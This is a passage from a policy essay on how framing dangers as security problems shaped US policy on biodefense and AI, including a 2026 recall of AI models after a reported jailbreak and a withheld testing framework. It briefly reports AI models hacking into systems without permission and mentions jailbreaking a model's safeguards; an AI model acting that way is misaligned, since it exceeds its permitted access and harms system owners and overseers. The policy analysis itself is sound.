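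The securitizing move did not lead to censorship, but it did change the rules for later research. While the board was still deciding, the government ordered its agencies to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Reviewing research before it is finished is better than acting afterward, because removing a method from a paper still leaves the virus in the laboratory.

### From a pause to a ban

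In 2014, CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. That October the White House stopped funding experiments that might make flu and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and had a health department panel review such proposals. The panel examined only a handful, and the department did not publish its members' names.

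The Biden administration wrote broader rules that were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Many of his supporters believed that COVID-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a claim that remains disputed. Officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the new rules and wanted strict ones, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of projects.

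*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in late July, almost eleven months behind schedule, and replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a germ more harmful in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern. A new board must review proposals that might turn into banned research. Scientists who fail to recognize and report that their work has turned into banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

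The policy's main weakness is the unclear boundary between its two categories. It bans research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result, but allows research that "could potentially" have one to go ahead after review. Scientists have to judge which category an experiment falls into before doing it, with their funding at stake. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would add to confusion. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

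Supporters of the ban can answer that an escaped virus could kill far more people than most experiments will save. The policy also exempts the development of essential medical products, and it no longer relies on a list of germs, which could miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted one. But the policy doesn't bind laboratories that take no federal money; only a new law could. Agencies were to set up the board in October and publish their guidance in November. The suspended projects stay suspended until both exist, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

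### Biodefense on the five measures

The security framing, together with the anthrax letters, brought biodefense a large and lasting increase in civilian money.

The growth of biodefense also brought vaccines, laboratories and enforceable rules on who may handle dangerous germs. Attacks were so rare beforehand that nobody can say whether these measures prevented any. The clearest benefits came during natural outbreaks.

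Threat assessment became more secretive, and the 2002 law exempted information about which germs each laboratory holds from freedom-of-information requests. Most research stayed open, including the bird flu papers. At Texas A&M, a records request uncovered an infection that federal inspectors had missed, which shows the value of openness.

The research agenda changed more in biodefense than in climate or cyber security. Scientists moved into work on germs likely to be used as weapons while money was plentiful. The fear of dangerous germs that brought this money has since led the government to ban some of the experiments it used to fund.

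Civilians kept most of the authority. The health department controlled most of the money, and the CDC and the agriculture department enforce the select-agent rules. But security officials have gained influence over some decisions. The attorney general's staff screen people who seek to handle select agents, and intelligence and defence agencies can contribute to the new board's reviews under the 2026 policy. The board only makes recommendations, and the agency funding the research still decides.

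## What has followed from framing AI as a security problem?

Politicians and scientists have described AI as two different threats. One is to the nation, if China gains a decisive lead or hostile hackers use AI to attack American networks. The other is to humanity. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have reason to build faster and share less in response to the first threat, but to slow down and make agreements with their rivals in response to the second.

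The two fears can still support the same policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if a government makes AI companies guard their best models against Chinese theft, it also helps keep those models from terrorists. The American government has mostly acted on the national version, and in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw a commercial model.

### Who used which language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American documents and statements from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "regulation", then counted the codes and checked which ones occurred together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, while "threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255.

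| | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| "Militarization" | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

"Regulation" occurred with "risk" about nine times as often as with "threat", although "risk" was only three times as common overall. "Militarization" showed no such skew, but it often appeared with "adversary". Naming an enemy therefore seems a better sign of a military approach than the word "threat". "Catastrophic", a word typical of people who worry about humanity as a whole, never appeared with "militarization".

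Government bodies differed widely in how they framed AI. In Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up about 3 percent and "militarization" 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. A 2020 report by Congress's own researchers had the highest share for "militarization", at 44 percent. A 2024 State Department speech used no security language.

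Most of the scientists wrote about the danger to humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior researchers, warned of catastrophe but proposed ordinary remedies such as research and international rules. The main exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay presented AI development as a contest between China and the free world.

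Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job largely determines its language. Most of the threat language came from Donald Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to tell whether the president's party mattered. Their sample is small, and they searched for government documents that discussed security, risks or emerging threats, which made a high count for "security" likely. Congress's researchers were writing about military AI, which explains their 44 percent better than their institution's outlook does. The counts also measure only securitizing moves, so they don't show whether any audience accepted them.

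### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, the AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that the institute would focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is safe, because an AI system can fail without anyone misusing it.

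That fear has proved at least partly wrong. Under its new name, the institute still studies failures that no one causes on purpose. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

The American institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety" without adding "security", but the department told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained at the time that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation, but a year later his department cited national security when it restricted two AI models.

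### A model that finds flaws

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

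Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also called the security of critical infrastructure a top national security priority, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

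A company, Anthropic, made the securitizing move that set off the events of 2026, and it had a commercial interest in advertising how capable its model was. But its claims were more concrete than the cyber-doom scenarios of the 1990s, because the software's maintainers could check the flaws and had already patched the examples Anthropic described.

### The order of 2 June

Trump responded eight weeks later with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA. Companies and agencies would use the clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle,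 to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first.

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold to become a "covered frontier model", after consulting several civilian officials, including the head of CISA. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developers and the government choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

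The order uses threat language by the standards of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. It refers to threats twice and to adversaries once, while "risk" appears only in the phrase "insider-risk". Yet its measures were voluntary and precautionary, which their scheme associates with risk-based framing. The government took a much more drastic step ten days after signing the order.

### A recall by export control

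On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against hacking, to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not immediately separate them from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

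The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. American officials, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would end.

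This is one party's account, and the government has not published its own evidence. Even so, the export order did not fit the danger Anthropic described well, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order's terms also excluded the British testers who had just been checking the safeguards. Companies that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software presumably had to stop too when it was switched off.

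Lawyers had to guess at the directive's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power against particular Chinese buyers of computer chips, but never to bar all foreigners from a product that had been freely available.

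Of the American government's actions on AI, this comes closest to what the Copenhagen School meant by an exceptional measure. It also shows that such a measure may need little persuasion. Congress had granted the power eight years earlier with other dangers in mind, so officials did not have to convince a new audience that Fable 5 was a threat.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until officials asked it to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic four days later, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to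 ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. On 8 July Axios reported that OpenAI had the government's approval for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the June order says. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, but it accepts that the danger from Mythos may have justified government action and that another president might have done the same. OpenAI did wait twelve days for approval, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. The arrangement is in one respect worse for companies than a licensing law, which would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal.

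The process has not stopped companies from releasing better models. By October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 and other new models to security professionals who had passed its checks.

### Sixty withheld pages

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was not classified, although its tests and thresholds were. In a September letter, a group of AI policy advocates praised the administration's efforts and asked Trump to release the framework (reproduced in ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with allied governments (*The Many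 Open Questions*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues the Trump administration, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies and White House offices on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to hand over the main documents.

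Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of withheld records that the government provided on 30 October. The 30 records total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, and another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

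Those messages begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and more than five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore clearing customers for early access before they had settled the rules for doing so.

The government argued that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it relied on applies only to properly classified information, so either officials classified the framework after August or the earlier report was wrong. The government has good reason to hide the hacking tests, because an enemy who knew them could work out which attacks it cannot detect. That reason hardly applies to the rules for taking part, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision.

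The publication of AI test results has also suffered. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026, *Tech Policy Press*) cites reports that the administration asked CAISI, the civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hickok contrasts this with medicines and cars, where officials publish their criteria and outsiders can examine at least some of the records.

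Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. The June order may have been an honest response to a jailbreak, or officials may have been continuing that dispute. If the reasons for the order were good, publishing them would have helped the government as well as its critics.

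### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord is not binding and at first had no dates. A government task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

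| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Bring in an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it is complying |

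Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and each company writes its own minimum standards. A company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and low standards.

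The accord is still broader than the June order, since it concerns the safety of models in general and the order deals only with hacking. The 2025 renaming removed "safety" from the American institute's title, but the president later signed a deal that uses the word.

### Who got the money?

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on its new AI institute in 2024. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The ceiling on each contract was twenty times what NIST could spend on the institute. Britain gave its AI testers more, with an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute.

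The American comparison is lopsided because buying and running AI systems costs far more than testing them. A fairer measure is whether the alarm of 2026 brought new money for testing, and there is little sign so far that it did. The June order relies on money Congress had already approved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Treasury had not asked for 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. The order told budget officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws.

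Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, valued at its own prices, and gave $4 million in cash to groups that maintain open-source software. The free use was nominally worth up to ten times what Congress had set aside for the institute in 2024.

### The case for the government's approach

The strongest argument for what the government did is that the danger was real. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. Waiting for Congress to pass a law might have taken years. The administration had an order within eight weeks of the announcement and a framework within four months.

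Supporters can also point to the value of early testing. The NSA knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency, so it may notice a dangerous ability that a company's own staff would miss. The Congressional Research Service thinks a 30-day window could help officials find weaknesses and possible misuse sooner, but warns that the system will have gaps if a major developer stays out or 30 days is too short.

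Some of this did not need a security framing. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before release, and government testers had worked on Fable 5 for weeks before its launch, before the framework existed. The order mainly added the classified tests, the NSA's authority over the threshold and a say in who gets early access. Those additions may be worth having, but the earlier civilian arrangements did a lot to make testing fast.

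The clearinghouse is the easiest part to justify. When a model finds thousands of flaws, several companies may waste time on the same one, and volunteers who maintain free software may receive more reports than they can read. A shared channel can sort the reports and send the urgent ones first. But it also gathers details of unrepaired flaws in one place, making it an attractive target for spies. Experts had already doubted that Gold Eagle could do everything officials promised, and the list of withheld documents included no terms for taking part in it.

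There is no public evidence yet that the order or the framework has reduced successful attacks. The best-documented repairs, including the fix for the old OpenBSD flaw, came from Anthropic's project and predate the order. Half a year is too short to expect more, and if the policy works, many of the attacks it prevents will never become public.

### Whose idea of safety?

An international report on AI safety published in 2026 divides the risks into misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society such as job losses. The June order directs testing at only one form of misuse. By August, defence analysts and lawmakers had other worries. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Companies had also disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked into systems without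 permission. A test of hacking ability may help to predict such cases but does nothing to prevent them.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race has led AI companies and officials to abandon safety methods that engineers developed during an actual arms race.

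Those methods start with a risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone has to act. The engineer Chauncey Starr suggested that nuclear power should never expose people to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, roughly the risk they accept in daily life. Engineers turn such a limit into a target for each part of a system. Under one common standard, equipment in the strictest of four classes may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, while the loosest class allows one failure in ten. The builders then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its target in its particular use.

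Starr thought engineers should measure the risks and leave elected governments to decide which ones were acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both. The companies promise that their models will not cause a "catastrophe" without defining the word or giving a failure rate. They test general abilities, although nobody would certify a vehicle without knowing what it was for. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set its targets, although a safety case is meant to show that a system has met targets set by someone else.

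Khlaaf and West expect this to weaken the armed forces. Commercial models learn from data an enemy could tamper with, and a model that chooses targets badly will kill the wrong people no matter how quickly the army adopted it. The Navy's chief information officer warned that such models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. The Pentagon later set up a Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up its experiments with them.

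The argument about thresholds is persuasive for military systems. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and ensure that the systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A commander also needs to know how often a system fails at a given task.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they dismiss tests of dangerous abilities as speculative. They wrote before Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in a carefully defended operating system, which showed that a model can do something dangerous. Testing for that ability serves a different purpose from proving that a system is fit for a job, and governments have reason to do both. The government has since adopted a threshold, but hardly the kind Starr had in mind, because an intelligence official sets it and the public can't find out what it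 is.

### Does security language block regulation?

Critics also claim that talk of a race with China gives politicians an excuse not to regulate. Khlaaf and West quote a 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". A December 2025 order is better evidence. In it, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and said the country was in a race with its adversaries. Executive Order 14409 itself begins by condemning "overly burdensome regulation".

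But the administration also opposed regulation for economic reasons and had cancelled Biden's AI order on its first day, so it might have resisted new laws even if nobody had mentioned China. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its supporters talked mainly about catastrophic risks, not foreign enemies. That fits the pattern in the speech-act study, though one state is weak evidence.

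In June 2026, security language led to one of the strongest interventions any government has made against an AI product. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that such language leaves companies free to do as they like. But it may have reduced the pressure for a law by showing officials that they could control releases without one. Just Security's lawyers wrote that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except private orders to individual companies.

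### Who is in charge?

The military has not taken over American AI policy. The Treasury leads the work on the clearinghouse, civilian officials helped design the framework, and the Commerce Department has taken the most forceful action so far. But intelligence officials have gained considerable authority. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the accord, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is one of its three vice-chairs.

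The NSA's role deserves the most attention. Its director also leads Cyber Command, which attacks foreign networks. The agency may now get a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, and may get it up to 30 days before the companies whose software has those flaws. The NSA has kept such flaws for spying before, as with EternalBlue. The June order doesn't settle what the agency must do with the flaws it finds while testing a company's model. The agency might send them to the clearinghouse or keep some under the existing rules.

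Congress and the courts have lost more influence than the civilian departments have. Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected in June that this power should come from a law with a fair and open process. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on whether the government may withhold the seven pages that contain the rules.

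## Why did the security label have different results in each field, and which of them does AI resemble?

The Clinton administration described climate change, computer networks and disease as security problems within a few years, but the three fields developed very differently. The table compares them with AI. The climate and cyber amounts are budget requests, and the security framing alone does not explain any of the amounts.

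| | Climate | Cyber | Biodefense | AI, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Little: about $5 billion for the Pentagon in 2024, mainly for its own property | A lot: about $27 billion for 2025, split between military and civilian bodies | A lot: civilian spending rose from $0.7 billion in 2001 to $5–6 billion a year | Large military contracts, but little sign of new money for testing |
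| Action | Sturdier bases, a few UN advisers | A military command, operations abroad, deadlines for patching | Vaccines, laboratories, rules on who may hold germs | A brief recall of two models, hacking tests, a voluntary accord |
| Secrecy | Hardly any | Extensive and lasting | Some, though most research stayed open | Extensive, within months |
| Research agenda | Changed slightly | New courses and scholarships, and research to resist the NSA | Changed a great deal | Official testing moved towards misuse |
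| Civilian control | Kept | Weakened, especially over military operations | Mostly kept | Civilian departments kept much of it, but intelligence officials gained authority |

Biodefense kept most of its research open even though it received a great deal of money, while AI policy became secretive before it received much new money for testing. AI's institutions most resemble those of cyber security. Judging whether that resemblance will last requires knowing why the security label had different results in each field.

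### A shock and an enemy

A shock helps a field most when people agree about what caused it. American officials had been warning of bioterrorism for years, but civilian biodefense spending rose nearly sixfold only after the anthrax letters. Cybersecurity was first funded without such a shock, though much of its later civilian money came after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. Climate change makes many disasters worse, but Congress pays for repairs, as it did after Hurricane Michael, without agreeing on the cause.

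So far, policymakers have responded to a demonstration of AI rather than a disaster. The Mythos announcement led to an executive order within eight weeks, but a president can sign an order without new funding. If an attack or accident killed people and was clearly blamed on AI, Congress would probably fund a response within a year, as it did in 2001.

Whether a field has an enemy to name explains who gets the money better than it explains how much money there is. Congress increased the biodefense budget without knowing who had sent the anthrax letters. *Biosecurity Reconsidered* describes how officials then extended the idea of biological security to outbreaks that no one causes on purpose. The 2006 American national security strategy placed pandemics in the same category as terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the government kept spending heavily on anthrax vaccine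 for the national stockpile. The armed forces gained the most authority in cyber security, which always had an enemy, although its identity kept changing. They gained almost nothing from climate change, which had no enemy.

AI has both kinds of danger. Chinese spies and criminal hackers are conventional enemies, but an AI system can also do harm that nobody intended. The Center for AI Policy points out that English speakers tend to say "security" when they fear an attack and "safety" when a machine might fail, while Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. If AI follows the pattern of the earlier fields, American security agencies will work hard on theft and misuse and do less about malfunction. The June 2026 order, under which models are tested only for hacking ability, is consistent with that.

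### An agency ready to spend

A security label has more effect when an agency can act on it at once. In 2002 NIAID already had review panels and thousands of scientists who knew how to apply for grants. The Pentagon and the NSA had skilled hackers before Cyber Command existed. The UN Security Council had no budget for climate, and the Pentagon spent most of its climate budget on its own bases.

NIST's civilian AI testers had a tiny budget compared with the NSA's and the Pentagon's. When officials wanted a quick test of AI models' hacking ability, the NSA was an obvious choice. Choosing it may have been sensible, but it meant that an existing budget gap helped determine who would control a new policy.

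Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found something similar across governments. They measured which words tended to appear close together in official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China. All three governments wrote about safety and risk, but the word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The European texts centred on certifying products, and the Chinese ones on labelling AI-generated content. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

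Some of that contrast must come from comparing different kinds of documents, such as a European statute and an American executive order. Nearby words are also little evidence of how rules are enforced. Still, the finding is consistent with the American history. Calling something a security problem puts existing institutions in charge of it, and their staff then treat it as the sort of problem they already know.

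### Who pays, and who owns the thing

The burden that action places on individuals explains the failures better than any other condition. Cutting emissions imposes costs on nearly everyone who heats a house or drives a car. The 46 House Republicans who supported climate language in the 2017 defence bill voted for a report, which cost their constituents almost nothing. Taxpayers each paid a little for biodefense, while laboratories and drug companies received large sums. When officials asked individuals to accept a personal risk, in the smallpox campaign, most civilians declined. The officials and the feared enemy were the same in the biodefense spending and the smallpox campaign, so the difference in burden probably mattered a great deal.

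This condition fairly favours action on AI. Stopping the release of a model directly affects a few companies and their customers, who are far fewer than the people a carbon tax would affect. However, those companies are rich, and the number of people who depend on them is growing. The recall of June 2026 lasted only 18 days, and a halt of several years would be much harder to sustain.

Ownership mattered because governments acted most freely on things they owned or paid for. The Pentagon could raise its own buildings above the flood line. NIAID could attach rules to its grants, but laboratories that took no federal money could ignore them. Private companies owned most computer networks, so civilian officials could do little more than advise them.

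Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects ownership to divide AI into two families, one made by companies for customers and the other made by states for military and intelligence work. He argues that engineers and customers deal with each other directly and think about particular problems, while security officials reason about distant rivals in the abstract. Commercial AI therefore becomes a security matter when politicians deliberately impose the officials' way of thinking on engineers and customers, which may fail if businesses trust their own experience more. The June export order fits this description well. The two families are harder to find, since the Pentagon signed contracts with the same companies that sell chatbots to the public, and the government's framework concerns who gets a model first rather than a separate kind of model.

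### Does secrecy help?

How secretive each field became depended less on whether secrecy helped defenders than on whether an intelligence agency was in charge. Companies can't repair flaws they haven't heard of, yet cyber security became the most secretive of the three older fields. Most biodefense research stayed public, even though a published method might help somebody make a weapon.

Secrecy was of little use in climate policy because it does not protect anyone from a flood. In AI, it can protect people when it covers a test of hacking ability or the files a thief would need to run a model, but secrecy about how a model malfunctions mostly keeps other developers from learning about the fault. The American government has kept secret both its tests and the rules for taking part in them, as the cyber precedent would suggest.

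### Was it the danger all along?

Perhaps the label hardly mattered, and each government responded to the danger itself. Anthrax frightened people and killed quickly, and scientists could make a vaccine against it, whereas warming is slow and has no comparable remedy. On this account, officials used security language because they already had reason to act.

Spending does not match the size of the danger, at least as measured by deaths. The anthrax letters killed five people, and heat kills many more every year. COVID-19 killed over a million Americans, but within six years the NIH was telling staff to delete "pandemic preparedness" from web pages. A better explanation is that governments respond to dangers that are sudden, visible and possible to fix. That fits all three fields fairly well, which means the security framing explains less of the difference between them.

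Some evidence suggests that the wording itself had an effect. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* (2024), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that "cyberspace" made the internet sound like another place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space, and so helped to justify Cyber Command. *What's in a name?* traces the same idea through American military doctrine and finds that the term made some arguments easier to make than others. But officials who wanted a command would have looked for a word to justify it, so the doctrine cannot show whether the word or the wish for a command came first. The label has also spread to other policy areas. In *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*, Schneier draws attention to a paper that shows policymakers recasting even antitrust and children's use of social media as cyber security, which gives them access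 to emergency powers.

Four cases can't settle why the security label had different results in each field. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and these fields cover at most four of them. The fields also aren't independent. The NSA shaped both cyber and AI policy, and the June order concentrated on hacking, so AI's resemblance to cyber security is partly a result of officials' choices.

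Comparisons within a field are more useful than comparisons between fields because they hold more things constant. From 1998 to 2001, American biodefense was already framed as a security problem, but the attack had not yet happened and spending stayed modest. This suggests that the anthrax letters of 2001 affected the amount of spending more than the security language did. The language and the existing institutions probably better explain what the money bought, since an attack by post did not require the country to build so many laboratories. For AI, the most useful comparison would be between governments that faced the same models in 2026, although only the American government could make Anthropic switch them off.

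### Sears on nations and humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied the related question of why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy civilization. He defended his doctoral thesis on it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died five months later.

In the abstract reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that two framings of a danger compete. Macrosecuritization frames it as a threat to humanity that requires rivals to restrain themselves together, while the national framing treats it as a threat to the nation, which must stay ahead of its rivals. Because no world government can speak for humanity, the great powers decide which framing prevails. When the national one does, they put their own power first and the attempt at macrosecuritization fails.

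Sears examined three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. He explained which story prevailed by how stable the balance of power was, how much influence each side's advocates had inside a government, and what political leaders believed about the threat.

The atomic case supports him best, because the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other more than they feared the bomb. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States already had the bomb and would keep it until the system was in place.

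The germ weapons treaty is a less convincing success. Richard Nixon had already given up American germ weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme. States may appeal to humanity's interests most readily when they are giving up something they do not much want. If so, their own interests determine both how they describe a treaty and whether they sign it.

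Another difficulty is that Sears defines a macrosecuritization as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to neutralize the danger. This makes it easy to find failure wherever a danger persists, whatever governments said about it. Successes are also hard to classify. Readers of Sears count the ozone agreement as a partial success for appeals made on behalf of humanity, but Marc Levy gave much of the credit to ordinary health policy.

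Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that speaking for humanity is as harmless as Sears hoped. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states are the most likely to do so. Hobson and Corry warn that the result could be a "global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states. Corry's older distinction between threats and risks also matters, because protecting humanity from everything that might one day destroy it could justify unlimited surveillance. This is a serious objection to emergency powers exercised in humanity's name, but a weaker one to an agreement such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments can join or leave.

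Other scholars question whether the two stories are so distinct. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that national security and humanity's survival are often intertwined, because a state that ignores humanity's survival will eventually lose its own security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes loss of control over AI alongside state rivalry and terrorism in a plan for American national security. It proposes that rival states deter each other from racing ahead by being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. States would then hold back for national reasons, although a peace that depends on threats of sabotage could easily break down.

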